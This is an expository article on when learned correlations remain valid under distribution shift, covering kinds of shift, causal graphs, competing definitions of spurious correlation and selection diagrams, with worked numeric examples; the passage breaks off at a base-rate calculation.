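# Spurious Correlations and Valid Proxies: When a Learned Correlation Supports Inference under Distribution Shift

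## Cues, targets and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictive model learned from and the data people later use it on. It matters because most predictive models rely on correlations. For example, if a certain shadow on an X-ray tends to occur with pneumonia in the training data, a model may learn to infer pneumonia from the shadow. If the two stop occurring together, the inference fails, often with no outward sign. Statisticians and computer scientists commonly call a correlation that fails in this way *spurious*, though they disagree about exactly what the word should cover. Other correlations hold despite large changes in the data, including many in which the thing observed does not cause the thing inferred.

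*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example, an imagined neural network that learns to tell cows from camels using labelled photographs. Most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts. The network fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The example is based on real photographs in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which shows pictures of cows with the labels that a commercial recognition service gave them. "Cow" was the top label for a cow in a pasture but was missing from the top five for cows at the sea.

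In this example, the background colour is a *cue*, an observed feature from which a person or a model infers something else (called a *sign* in older philosophical texts). The animal is the *target*, the thing inferred, and its shape is a second cue. The *training distribution*, written P(X, Y), gives the probability of each combination of inputs X and target Y in the photographs that the designers collected. The photographs given to the network in use have their own distribution, the *deployment distribution*. An *environment* is any source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one year. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries, one where 80% of the cow photographs show green pasture and another where 90% do.

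The network arrived at its landscape rule through *empirical risk minimisation*, the usual way to train a classifier. The designers choose a loss function ℓ, which gives a larger number the further the model's answer lies from the right one. Training then adjusts the model f to make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This average is the empirical risk. It stands in for the true risk, the expected loss over the whole distribution, which nobody can compute without all the data. The substitution makes sense if the training examples are independent draws from the distribution on which the model will be used. If they come from a different one, the model may do much worse in deployment because training minimised the risk on the wrong distribution, as Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Distribution Shift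 and AI Safety*.

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the cow story into a small probability model. In its three basic environments, the background matches the animal with probability 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. The model also makes the background features a hundred times larger in scale than the animal features, so that the background is easier to learn. The table compares the training distribution at 0.95, with cows and camels equally common, to a deployment in which each animal is equally likely to appear on either background.

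| Photograph | Share in training | Share in deployment | Background rule correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 47.5% | 25% | Yes |
| Camel on sand | 47.5% | 25% | Yes |
| Cow on sand | 2.5% | 25% | No |
| Camel on grass | 2.5% | 25% | No |

A rule based on the background alone gets 95% of the training photographs right but only 50% of the deployment photographs, which is no better than chance. The cow on sand and the camel on grass are *conflict cases*, examples where two cues that agreed in training point to different answers. Because they make up only a twentieth of the training set, getting them all wrong adds little to the average loss. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) explains that a network would rely on the background because the signal is very easy to use and barely hurts the loss. The formula has no term for whether a feature is incidental. So,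 according to *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a model will favour an incidental feature if it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn.

Even a perfectly trained model would rely somewhat on the background. When fog or distance hides the animal's shape, the background is evidence about the animal as long as the photographs come from the training distribution, so the best possible predictor for that distribution would use it.

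### The kinds of shift

If deployment may differ from training in any way whatever, no method can promise anything. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *Environment and Distribution Shift*, makes the point with cats and dogs. Suppose that the pictures stay exactly as they were and all the labels swap overnight. From the pictures alone, nobody could tell this case from one in which nothing had changed. Researchers therefore sort shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. They start from the fact that one can split the joint distribution in two equivalent ways:

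P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(Y | X) is the probability of the target given the inputs, which a classifier is trained to estimate, and P(X | Y) is the probability of the inputs given the target.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of the inputs (covariates), P(X), changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same. The model may well fail because it wasn't trained on dark images, even though the relation it should have learned still holds.

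In *label shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of preventive measures that make an infection rarer without changing the clinical picture in those who catch it. A symptom can then become much weaker evidence of infection, even though the infection causes it as often as before. Suppose a symptom occurs in 90% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people. In a clinic where half the patients are infected, a patient with the symptom has a 0.9 probability of infection. In a clinic where one patient in ten is infected, infected and uninfected patients with the symptom each make up 9% of all patients, so the probability falls to 0.5.

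In *concept shift*, P(Y | X) itself changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* mentions the diagnostic criteria for mental illness as an example. When psychiatrists revise them, a patient with the same complaints may get a different diagnosis. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on detecting shift in models for tabular data, notes that if P(Y | X) changes and P(X) does not, a monitor with access only to the inputs cannot detect the shift, however much damage it does. Detecting it requires new labels.

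In *subpopulation shift*, the training and deployment data contain the same groups in different proportions, while the distribution within each group stays the same. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020), a collection of test datasets for distribution shift, includes the task of classifying online comments as toxic or not. The groups are comments that mention particular demographics, some of them rare in training, and the aim is high accuracy on every group. *WILDS* distinguishes this from *domain generalisation*, where the deployment data contain groups absent from training, such as patients of a new hospital. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2023) defines subpopulation shift more broadly, to include cases where some attributes are absent from the training data.

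These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tabulates the usual definitions and finds that they often don't specify whether the remaining distributions also change. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, defines concept shift as any change in P(Y | X), without requiring that P(X) stay fixed. By that definition, the two clinics show concept shift as well as label shift, because the probability of infection given the symptom fell from 0.9 to 0.5. In practice, a change in the labels can also be followed by a change in the inputs, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses such combinations.

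The change from the second column of the cow table to the third can be classified as three kinds of shift, depending on how the photographs are described. If they are divided into four groups, it is a subpopulation shift. If the input is the whole photograph, and the photograph always shows clearly which animal is in it, P(Y | X) stays the same and the change is a covariate shift. If the input is only the background, the change is a concept shift in the strictest sense, because grass appears in half of the photographs both times but the probability of a cow given grass drops from 0.95 to 0.5. Whether "the relation between input and target" holds therefore depends on which cue is used as the input.

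### Causal graphs and interventions

The categories describe what changed in the probabilities, but predicting what is likely to change requires some idea of how the data are generated. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes covariate shift as an intuitive assumption when the inputs cause the target, and label shift as most relevant when the target causes the inputs, as an illness causes its symptoms. A feature that influences the target is called a *causal feature*, and one that the target influences is called an *anticausal feature*.

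A causal graph records such influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the technique to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. A missing arrow means that there is no direct influence. Each node has an equation that computes its value from the nodes with arrows into it, plus random noise. The graph shows which variables enter each equation but not how strong their influence is, which is why the computer scientist Judea Pearl's blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, calls such graphs a qualitative abstraction of the full model.

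Three nodes can form three basic patterns. In a chain, such as exposure → infection → fever, exposure and fever correlate because exposure leads to infection, which leads to fever. In a fork, such as ice-cream sales ← hot weather → sunburn, ice-cream sales and sunburn correlate although neither influences the other, because hot weather is their *common cause*, or confounder. In both patterns, the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of the middle variable. For example, among equally hot days, ice-cream sales don't help predict sunburn.

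In a collider, by contrast, two independent causes become correlated once their common effect is known. In burglary → alarm ← earthquake, someone who hears the alarm suspects a burglary, but suspects it less after learning of an earthquake. Colliders matter for training data because inclusion in the dataset can be the common effect. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. The start-up took its sick samples from patients and its healthy ones from university students. Age and illness both affected whose blood was included, so almost any difference between old and young blood would have seemed to indicate the disease.

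The cow and camel case fits into a graph with four nodes:

Background ← Region → Animal → Shape

The region where the photographer worked influences both what the ground looks like and which animals live there. This common cause makes background and animal correlate. Shape is an anticausal feature because the kind of animal determines its outline. No arrow runs from Background to Animal because standing on grass does not make an animal a cow. This is a simplification, since photographers' habits surely matter too, but it is enough to show what an intervention does.

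An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and thereby cuts it off from its usual causes. On the graph one deletes every arrow that points into the variable, as Gutmann (2025) shows in his lecture slides, and leaves all the others in place. Pearl's notation for setting X to the value x is do(x). Suppose that an editor pastes a grass background behind every animal in the collection. The arrow from Region to Background is gone, and with it the only path that connected Background with Animal. Under the training distribution,

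P(cow | grass) = 0.95, but P(cow | do(grass)) = P(cow) = 0.5.

The first number is the probability that a picture contains a cow, given that we observe grass in it. The second is the probability of a cow after we add grass to the picture without changing the animals.

*ML beyond Curve Fitting* explains the same difference with the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. The reading closely tracks the boiler pressure, so P(pressure | reading) is concentrated around the reading. Pushing the needle by hand doesn't change the boiler pressure, so P(pressure | do(reading)) is the ordinary distribution of pressures, whatever the needle shows.

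Arjovsky and colleagues use a chain of three equations to show how an intervention can affect a predictor. The variable X₁ is random noise around zero, the target Y is X₁ plus more noise, and X₂ is Y plus further noise, which gives the graph X₁ → Y → X₂. In one of their training environments, the noise terms in X₁ and Y each have a variance of 10. The best linear prediction of Y from X₂ alone is then about 0.95 times X₂, and it predicts Y well. If an intervention replaces the third equation and sets X₂ to a million, this rule predicts about 950,000, while Y still varies within ten or so of zero. If the intervention set X₁ to a million instead, Y would move to about a million, and a rule that predicts Y from X₁ would still be accurate.

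In deployment, other people often intervene on the cue, sometimes in response to the model. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender who finds that applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay and applicants in sneakers tend to default, and who starts granting loans on that basis. This gives applicants a reason to change their shoes, and soon they all wear Oxfords, though none of them is any more creditworthy than before.

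High accuracy in training is not enough for a cue to support a conclusion elsewhere, since the background rule was 95% accurate in training. The cue does not have to be a cause of the target either, although the chain of equations seems to suggest that it does. The espresso gauge has no influence on the boiler, yet it remains a sound guide to the pressure in any kitchen where the gauge works and nobody touches the needle. Nor is it enough for the cue to be a cause. Exposure to a virus causes infection, but a model that learned how often exposure led to infection before a vaccination campaign will badly overestimate the risk afterwards.

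## What makes a correlation spurious

Researchers call a correlation *spurious* for at least four reasons: a third variable is behind it, the cue does not influence the target, the correlation does not hold in other environments, or the designer did not want the model to use the cue. The link between grass and cows is spurious by all four definitions, so three other cases are more useful for showing how they differ.

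Moonlight and tides both follow the phase of the moon. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) point out that altering the tide would not directly change the light at night, yet a model that predicted tides from the night's peak brightness might do reasonably well. The relation is nonlinear because the tidal range, the difference between high and low water, is greatest near both full moon and new moon. Very bright and very dark nights therefore both have large tides, while half-lit nights have small ones.

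The X-ray case comes from a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of neural networks that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Bell and Wang recount that the networks had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put it in slightly different positions, so its position indicated the hospital, which in turn indicated how common pneumonia was.

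The last case is the symptom from the two clinics, which is an effect of the infection and not a cause of it.

### Third variables and flukes

In 1897, the statistician Karl Pearson published a paper on a spurious correlation that can arise when biologists compare ratios of measurements. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, derives the effect. Take three uncorrelated quantities X₁, X₂ and X₃, and form the ratios X₁/X₃ and X₂/X₃. The correlation between the two ratios is approximately

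ρ = v₃² / √[(v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²)]

where each v is the standard deviation of a quantity divided by its mean. If all three v are equal, ρ is 0.5. Suppose that someone measures three kinds of bone, groups the measurements in threes completely at random, and divides the first two in each group by the third. The ratios will still correlate at about 0.5, because a long third bone makes both of them small.

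This correlation is quite stable. Anyone who repeats the procedure on bones with the same relative variation will get about 0.5 again, and one ratio helps predict the other. But it would be a mistake to infer that the bones themselves vary together.

Pearson also used the word for mixtures of unlike groups, which he said will show some correlation even if there is none within any group. On a slide titled *Pearson's Shock*, Judea Pearl quotes his remark that this "may properly be called spurious". The correlation between the X-ray token and pneumonia fits this description. Suppose two hospitals each supply half of the images. At the first, 40% of patients have pneumonia and 90% of images show the token on the left. At the second, both figures are 10%. Within each hospital, the token's position is unrelated to whether the patient has pneumonia. In the pooled collection, 37% of images with the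 token on the left come from patients with pneumonia, compared with 13% of the others.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave this pattern a general form in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* sets out his conditions. If two simultaneous events A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, so that P(A and B) > P(A) · P(B), there is an earlier common cause C such that

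P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
P(B | C) > P(B | not C)
P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) · P(B | C)
P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) · P(B | not C)

The last two lines mean that A and B are uncorrelated once we know whether C occurred. Philosophers say that C *screens off* A from B. If C is "the image comes from the first hospital", the invented numbers meet all four conditions. The tide example needs an extension because the moon's phase has many values. Another version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes this extension, in which each value of the common cause screens off the two events.

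Screening off is not enough to show that a correlation is spurious. In the chain exposure → infection → fever, infection screens off fever from exposure, even though exposure causes fever. In *Spurious Correlation*, Simon (1954) argues that testing whether a correlation is genuine requires adding further variables and equations, and making enough assumptions to identify the parameters of this wider system. If the two original variables are causally related in it, the correlation is genuine. On this account, the symptom's correlation with infection is genuine, but the token's correlation with pneumonia is spurious because the hospital produces it and neither variable influences the other.

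Some spurious correlations have no common cause. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate, year by year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation is 0.95. Yule imagined someone crediting both declines to the progress of science, and dismissed the idea as nonsense. He did not accept time itself as a common cause either. He thought the correlation was a fluke that would disappear in a much longer record.

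The standard significance test gave odds of many millions to one against such a correlation arising by chance. Yule concluded that the test did not apply, because it assumes that each observation is independent of the one before, but both series fell more or less steadily. He illustrated the problem with two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart, which have zero correlation over a full cycle. Over a very short stretch, both curves are nearly straight lines, so their correlation is close to +1 or −1, depending on where the stretch begins. In randomly chosen stretches shorter than a cycle, the most common correlations are those furthest from the true value of zero.

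The philosopher Elliott Sober has a similar example, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain, which have both risen for separate reasons. *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* discusses it alongside the mathematical result that one can enlarge any classical probability space to include screening-off events for its correlations. A candidate for the third variable therefore always exists mathematically. We need background knowledge to judge whether that candidate corresponds to anything real, which is why Simon's extra assumptions are unavoidable.

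### Causal influence

A causal definition covers both flukes and common causes. The simplest version counts a correlation as spurious if the cue does not influence the target. Moonlight, the token and the church marriages are then spurious, as one would expect. But the symptom and the cow's shape also count as spurious, because both are anticausal features, and hardly anyone who objects to relying on the grass would call these features spurious too.

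*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) introduces a set of about 152,000 generated pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. It avoids this result by defining a correlated, non-causal feature as one that often occurs with a class but does not cause it, "nor vice versa". Under this two-way definition, the symptom and the cow's shape are acceptable cues, but the grass, the token and the moonlight are not.

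Lynch and colleagues call such a feature spurious only if the classifier treats it as a feature of the class, so whether a feature is spurious depends partly on the model. They add that spurious features are not always harmful, since people use context too. In their view, a background becomes harmful when it alone can make the classifier report a dog that is not in the picture.

### Instability

Many machine-learning researchers care less about causes than about whether a correlation will last. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if they do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. To make this exact, one can choose a set of environments and require P(Y | cue), the probability of the target given the cue, to be the same in all of them. The token does not meet this requirement. Suppose a third hospital also puts it on the left in 90% of images, but only 10%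 of its patients have pneumonia and position is unrelated to illness there. A left-hand token then goes with pneumonia in 10% of cases rather than 37%. Moonlight meets the requirement, at least at a single harbour with dark, clear skies, because the same phases of the moon come with much the same tides there every year.

Whether the symptom's relation to infection counts as stable depends on how strictly stability is defined. If the probability of infection given the symptom must be the same in both clinics, the relation is unstable. But the symptom is nine times as common in infected people as in uninfected people, so it multiplies the odds of infection by 9 in both clinics, from 1:1 to 9:1 in the first and from 1:9 to 1:1 in the second. Lynch and colleagues use a much more lenient criterion to build part of their benchmark, where the correlation between a background and a breed changes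 sign, from positive in training to negative in the test. The symptom is stable by that criterion because it raises the odds of infection in both clinics.

Anyone who defines spuriousness by instability must also specify which environments count, and Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely do. No correlation survives every possible change in the data, so requiring a correlation to hold everywhere would make all correlations spurious. Considering only "natural" shifts still leaves a choice, because a correlation may hold in photographs from another city but not in photographs from another continent. The moonlight cue would also fail if the town installed floodlights at the harbour, because a light meter there would then read about the same every night, whatever the tide.

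These definitions are easy to confuse, as the survey by Ye and colleagues shows. Its abstract describes spurious correlations as ones that tend to change when the data shift, and its second section begins with correlations that do not imply causation. The formal definition that follows uses a third idea, in which each training example x with label y has a spurious attribute a that is "non-predictive" of y, and the spurious correlation is the association between y and a. If "predictive" refers to the training data, this is close to a contradiction, because an attribute associated with the label helps predict it there. The definition makes sense only if "non-predictive" means non-causal, or not predictive somewhere else. Ye and colleagues explain that the same attribute occurs with two different labels, so a model relying on it will get some examples wrong, but this is true of every fallible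 cue, including the symptom.

### Intention

Bell and Wang studied which of these meanings researchers use in practice. They searched Semantic Scholar for open-access papers that matched "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut" and had at least one citation, and found 713 from machine learning, language processing and computer vision. They screened a random 200 of these and kept 49, then added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. Both authors coded these 65 papers independently, compared their interpretations and agreed on a codebook. With a research assistant, they then applied it to the other 513 papers and found 222 relevant, bringing the final sample to 287.

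Only 12 of the 287 papers, or 4%, characterised spuriousness causally. The others mostly relied on what Bell and Wang call pragmatic frames, judgements about what a correlation does in practice. They found four:

- In 126 papers (44%), the frame was generalisability. A model should use correlations that hold on unseen data.
- In 104 papers (36%), it was relevance. A model should use correlations that are relevant to the task.
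- In 80 papers (28%), it was harmfulness. A model should avoid correlations that do social or ethical harm.
- In 53 papers (18%), it was human-likeness. A model should use the correlations that a person would use for the same task.

A paper could have several frames, so the figures add up to more than 287. The 4% may understate how common causal definitions are in the field, because the search terms would miss papers that mention only confounding or invariance. Definitions in the other categories can also be partly causal. For example, Bell and Wang quote Arjovsky and colleagues under generalisability, although the quoted paper uses interventions on a causal graph to define which environments count. A few misclassified papers would not change the overall pattern.

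Generalisability is the same as the instability definition. Relevance, harmfulness and human-likeness depend on what someone wants from the model, so whether a correlation counts as spurious by these criteria can change while the data stay the same. Bell and Wang illustrate this with a photograph of a man holding up a fish, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The photograph is labelled "tench", the species of the fish. The man is irrelevant only because the task is to name a single object and the list of labels has no entry for "angler". He would be essential to someone who wanted a description of the whole scene.

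Human-likeness can be too strict a criterion for medical systems, because developers often want them to outperform doctors and may need cues that doctors do not use. Under the harmfulness criterion, even a stable correlation can count as spurious. For example, comments that mention minority groups are more often toxic than other comments, because these groups receive a lot of abuse. Bell and Wang explain that a filter that uses this correlation will also penalise innocent comments that contain words such as "gay" or "lesbian".

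The token counts as spurious under all four frames because it has nothing to do with lungs, it may mislead at a new hospital, no physician would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient. Whether moonlight counts as spurious depends on the designer's purpose. A designer who wants to model how the moon moves the sea has reason to object to it, but one who only wants a tide forecast does not.

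### Where the definitions disagree

In the table, "yes" means the correlation is spurious by the definition at the head of the column. Besides the three test cases, the table includes Pearson's ratios, Yule's marriages, and exposure to a virus before and after a vaccination campaign.

| Cue → target | A common cause produces it | The cue does not influence the target | Neither influences the other | It changes across environments | The designer objects to the cue |
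|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight → tidal range | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, at one dark harbour | No, for a forecast |
| Token → pneumonia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symptom → infection | No | Yes | No | Depends on how strict the test is | No |
| One bone ratio → another | Yes, the shared divisor | Yes | Yes | No, if relative variation stays the same | Yes, for a study of growth |
| Church marriages → death rate | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, as Yule expected | Yes |
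| Exposure → infection | No | No | No | Yes, after vaccination | No |

A non-causal correlation can be reliable, and a causal one can be unreliable. Moonlight does not influence the tide but predicts it well year after year. Exposure to a disease does influence infection, but predictions based on exposure can become inaccurate after people are vaccinated.

A non-causal correlation can still be reliable. People often treat "non-causal" and "unreliable" as the same thing, partly because the grass and the token, two of the field's favourite examples, are both. The two properties are also related, since a correlation that comes from a common cause can break when someone changes the cue directly. But that correlation may still hold under all the changes that actually occur, depending on what is likely to vary.

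### The case for the causal definition

The causal definition is still worth keeping because it addresses what would happen if somebody changed the cue, which reliable prediction alone does not establish. A doctor needs to know that lowering a fever will not cure the infection. Similarly, floodlighting a harbour will not raise the tide. Bell and Wang also note that "spurious" already means non-causal in statistics and most sciences, so giving it a different meaning in machine learning is likely to cause confusion.

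The causal definition depends less on circumstances than its rivals do, because a causal graph settles whether a correlation is spurious. Whether a correlation is unstable depends on which environments are considered, and whether it is unwanted depends on what a designer wants. Either can change without any change in how the data arise. The causal definition can also help identify a problem earlier. Testing stability directly requires data from a second environment, and the model may already be in use there by the time those data are available. Someone who knows that the token has no effect on the lungs can foresee that a change in technicians' habits will cause trouble.

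The moonlight case is consistent with a definition of this kind. Defenders of the definition can say that some spurious correlations are good for prediction, and Bell and Wang themselves describe the correlation between moonlight and tides as technically spurious but useful. If researchers used "unreliable", "irrelevant" and "harmful" for the other complaints, readers could tell which complaint they meant.

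This seems right as a point about vocabulary. But machine-learning researchers mostly use "spurious" as a reason to remove a cue, and the causal definition does not provide such a reason. A forecaster who removed every non-causal cue would lose the moonlight, and under the one-way version a doctor would lose every symptom. The definition is also hard to apply to photographs or text, because the training data are usually a fixed snapshot in which nobody can intervene and, as Bell and Wang observe, the underlying causal graph is almost always unknown.

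Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify which inference the correlation is supposed to support. A correlation is spurious for a particular inference if it does not support that inference. At a dark harbour, we can infer from a bright night that the tide will be large, but the same correlation does not support the inference that lighting up the harbour will raise the tide. Similarly, the correlation between Pearson's ratios is a poor reason to think that bones grow together, but a fair basis for guessing one ratio from the other. For a classifier in use, the inference is usually a prediction about new cases from some range of environments. The causal graph matters because it helps to show whether the relation between cue and target will hold across that range.

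## When a correlation supports a conclusion in deployment

What a model has learned about a cue carries over to deployment unchanged if two conditions hold. The probability of the target given the cue must be the same in both settings:

P_deployment(Y | X = x) = P_training(Y | X = x)

In addition, every cue value x that occurs in deployment must have occurred in training. Otherwise, the right-hand side can't be estimated from the training data for that value, so the equation can't be used even if it is true. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) mentions handwritten sevens. If a training set contains only sevens without a dash through the stem, nothing in it determines how a model should label a dashed seven, even though people give both forms the same label.

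Cue values that are rare in training cause a milder form of the problem. Suppose that Y is exactly X², and that nearly all training values of X are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line through these data is about X − 1/6, which is never off by more than 1/6 in that range. At X = 3 it predicts about 2.8, but the true value is 9, even though the relation between X and Y is the same everywhere. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) warns that the fitted rule may need to change even if P(Y | X) is stable, because learning from limited data favours simple functions that fit well where training inputs are common. The usual remedy is to weight each training example by P_deployment(x) / P_training(x), so that inputs typical of deployment count for more. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024),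 which summarises 18 papers on clinical prediction models, lists such weighting as useful for covariate shift but unable to correct concept shift.

### Selection diagrams

Whether P(Y | X) stays the same depends on which parts of the data-generating process change. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) developed a way to diagram these changes. Their example is applying the results of a trial in Los Angeles to New York. Pearl and Bareinboim criticized the literature on such transfers for mostly listing "threats", or things that could go wrong, and rarely stating the assumptions that would justify a transfer.

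Their *selection diagram* starts from a causal graph that both populations share. It adds a node E, for "environment", with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism (its equation and random noise) may differ between the populations. The missing arrows represent the important assumptions. Leaving out the arrow from E to fever, for instance, means assuming that infection produces fever in the same way in both populations. Without any such assumptions, E has an arrow to every variable, and nothing learned in one population applies to the other.

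Pearl and Bareinboim mainly wanted to transfer causal effects measured in experiments. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, use the same diagrams for prediction. A prediction is stable if the target is independent of E given the cue:

P(Y | X, E) = P(Y | X)

In other words, once we know the cue, learning which hospital or city a case comes from tells us nothing more about the target.

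We can check this on the graph by tracing every path between E and Y, regardless of arrow direction. Knowing the middle variable of a chain or a fork blocks the path, while a collider blocks the path unless we know it or one of its effects. If every path is blocked given the cue, the independence holds whatever the probabilities are. If any path is open, P(Y | X) will generally differ between environments, though particular probabilities can cancel the difference.

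### Four causal structures

A cue can cause its target, result from it, share a cause with it, or correlate with it only because of how someone collected the sample.

When the cue causes the target, as in exposure → infection, P(Y | X) stays the same if the cue becomes more or less common. The only path from E to infection is then E → exposure → infection, and conditioning on exposure blocks it. Schölkopf and colleagues justify this by assuming that a mechanism is independent of its input, so a change in the input gives no reason to expect a change in the mechanism. Their example is predicting how cells splice genetic sequences. The sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing mechanism may be much the same, so a causal model of it could apply to more than one species.

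P(Y | X) changes when the target's response to the cue changes, as with the vaccination campaign in the exposure example. The change may also affect an intermediate step. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) discusses a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia using data on hospital patients. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital tended to admit them directly to intensive care. The original study was meant to help decide whom to admit, and the prediction was dangerously wrong for patients still waiting for that decision. In the diagram, E points at intensive care, which lies between asthma and death. If the data had recorded who went to intensive care, a prediction from asthma and intensive care together would have been stable.

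A hidden common cause can make a causal cue unreliable even when only the cue's own distribution changes. Suppose that a daily walk halves everyone's risk of a heart attack, from 10% to 5% in healthy people and from 40% to 20% in frail people. Half the population is frail, but the data do not record who. In training, 80% of healthy people and 20% of frail people take walks, so 8% of walkers and 34% of non-walkers have heart attacks. Doctors then start prescribing walks to frail patients, until 80% of frail people and only 20% of healthy people take them. Walking still halves each person's risk, but now 17% of walkers have heart attacks, compared with 16% of non-walkers. This can happen because conditioning on walking opens the path E → walking ← frailty → heart attack, where E is the environment.

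Many classifiers predict causes from effects, as *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) points out. When someone writes the digit 7, for example, their intention produces the image, and the classifier has to infer the intention from the image. Schölkopf and colleagues call this *anticausal* prediction.

An anticausal cue does not generally keep its exact rate under either of the two changes. If the target becomes more or less common, E points directly at the target, and knowing the cue cannot block that arrow. If the target starts to produce the cue differently, as when a new variant of a virus causes different symptoms, the path is E → cue ← target, and knowing the cue opens it. We can correct for a change in how common the target is, because P(X | Y) stays the same. A decisive cue needs no such correction: if only cows have a certain shape, a picture showing that shape shows a cow, however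 rare cows are. This is why changes in how common each animal is do little harm to recognizing animals in clear photographs.

The direction of causation also matters when cue values fall outside the training range. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that natural mechanisms are continuous, so a model that has learned one may be able to extrapolate from cause to effect. Inferring the cause from the effect can be much harder, because a small measurement error in the effect may correspond to a large difference in the cause. They assume that training identifies the mechanism and does not just imitate it on familiar inputs, an assumption they describe as an intuitive belief.

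Schölkopf and colleagues derived a testable prediction from the assumption that mechanism and input are independent. If the distribution of a cause contains no information about how it produces its effect, extra unlabelled inputs should not help a model predict effects from causes, but they may help it predict causes from effects. They tested this by re-analysing other researchers' published results. On seven regression datasets that they considered anticausal or confounded, unlabelled data reduced the error every time (p = 0.016). On nine causal datasets, they found no significant improvement (p = 0.65). This is modest support for the assumption, because they classified the datasets by their own judgement and a non-significant result on nine datasets does not show that the effect is absent.

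In the third structure, a common cause influences both cue and target. P(Y | X) then generally changes if the common cause becomes more or less frequent, or if the cue or the target starts to respond to it differently. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria describe a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which the data do not record, raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart disease. Hospitals differ in how readily they do so, so E points at aspirin. Patients who take aspirin are more likely to have lung cancer in a hospital that gives it mainly to smokers, but not in one that gives it to everyone.

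The obvious solution is to ignore aspirin and use only chest pain, but this does not work either. Aspirin relieves chest pain, so chest pain is an effect of the collider in E → aspirin ← smoking → cancer, and knowing about it opens the path. Neither cue is stable, alone or with the other. Subbaswamy and colleagues propose to calculate the prediction as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use from outside:

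P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) · P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

The symbol ∝ means that one still has to rescale the results for "cancer" and "no cancer" to add up to 1. The formula takes into account that aspirin hides pain but does not treat aspirin as a sign of smoking, so differences in prescribing no longer matter.

The last structure arises when cue and target both affect which cases enter the sample. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate it with two independent coins that someone tosses repeatedly, recording only the tosses with at least one tail. In these records, a head on the first coin guarantees a tail on the second, while after a tail on the first coin the second is equally likely to land either way. Among all tosses, the first coin doesn't help predict the second. A model trained on the records would fail if people applied it to all tosses, but it would be right about new tosses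 recorded under the same rule. Selection that depends only on the cue leaves P(Y | X) unchanged, and selection that depends only on the target has the same effect as changing how common the target is.

| Structure | What changes | Rate of the target given the cue | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue → target | How common the cue is | Stays the same | Nothing, within the training range |
| Cue → target | How the target responds | Changes | New labelled data |
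| Cue → target, with a hidden common cause | How the cue arises | Changes | Recording the common cause |
| Target → cue | How common the target is | Changes | Bayes' rule with the new base rate |
| Target → cue | How the target produces the cue | Changes | Measuring the cue's new error rates |
| Cue ← common cause → target | How frequent the common cause is | Changes | Recording the cause or estimating its new frequency |
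| Cue ← common cause → target | How the cue responds to the cause | Changes | Predicting from the cause itself |
| Cue → selection ← target | The selection rule | Changes | A sample that follows the deployment rule |

### Correcting the base rate

Suppose that a test for a disease is positive in 90% of people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and negative in 95% of people who do not (its specificity). The developers try it out in a clinic where half the patients have the disease. There,

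P(disease | positive) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95

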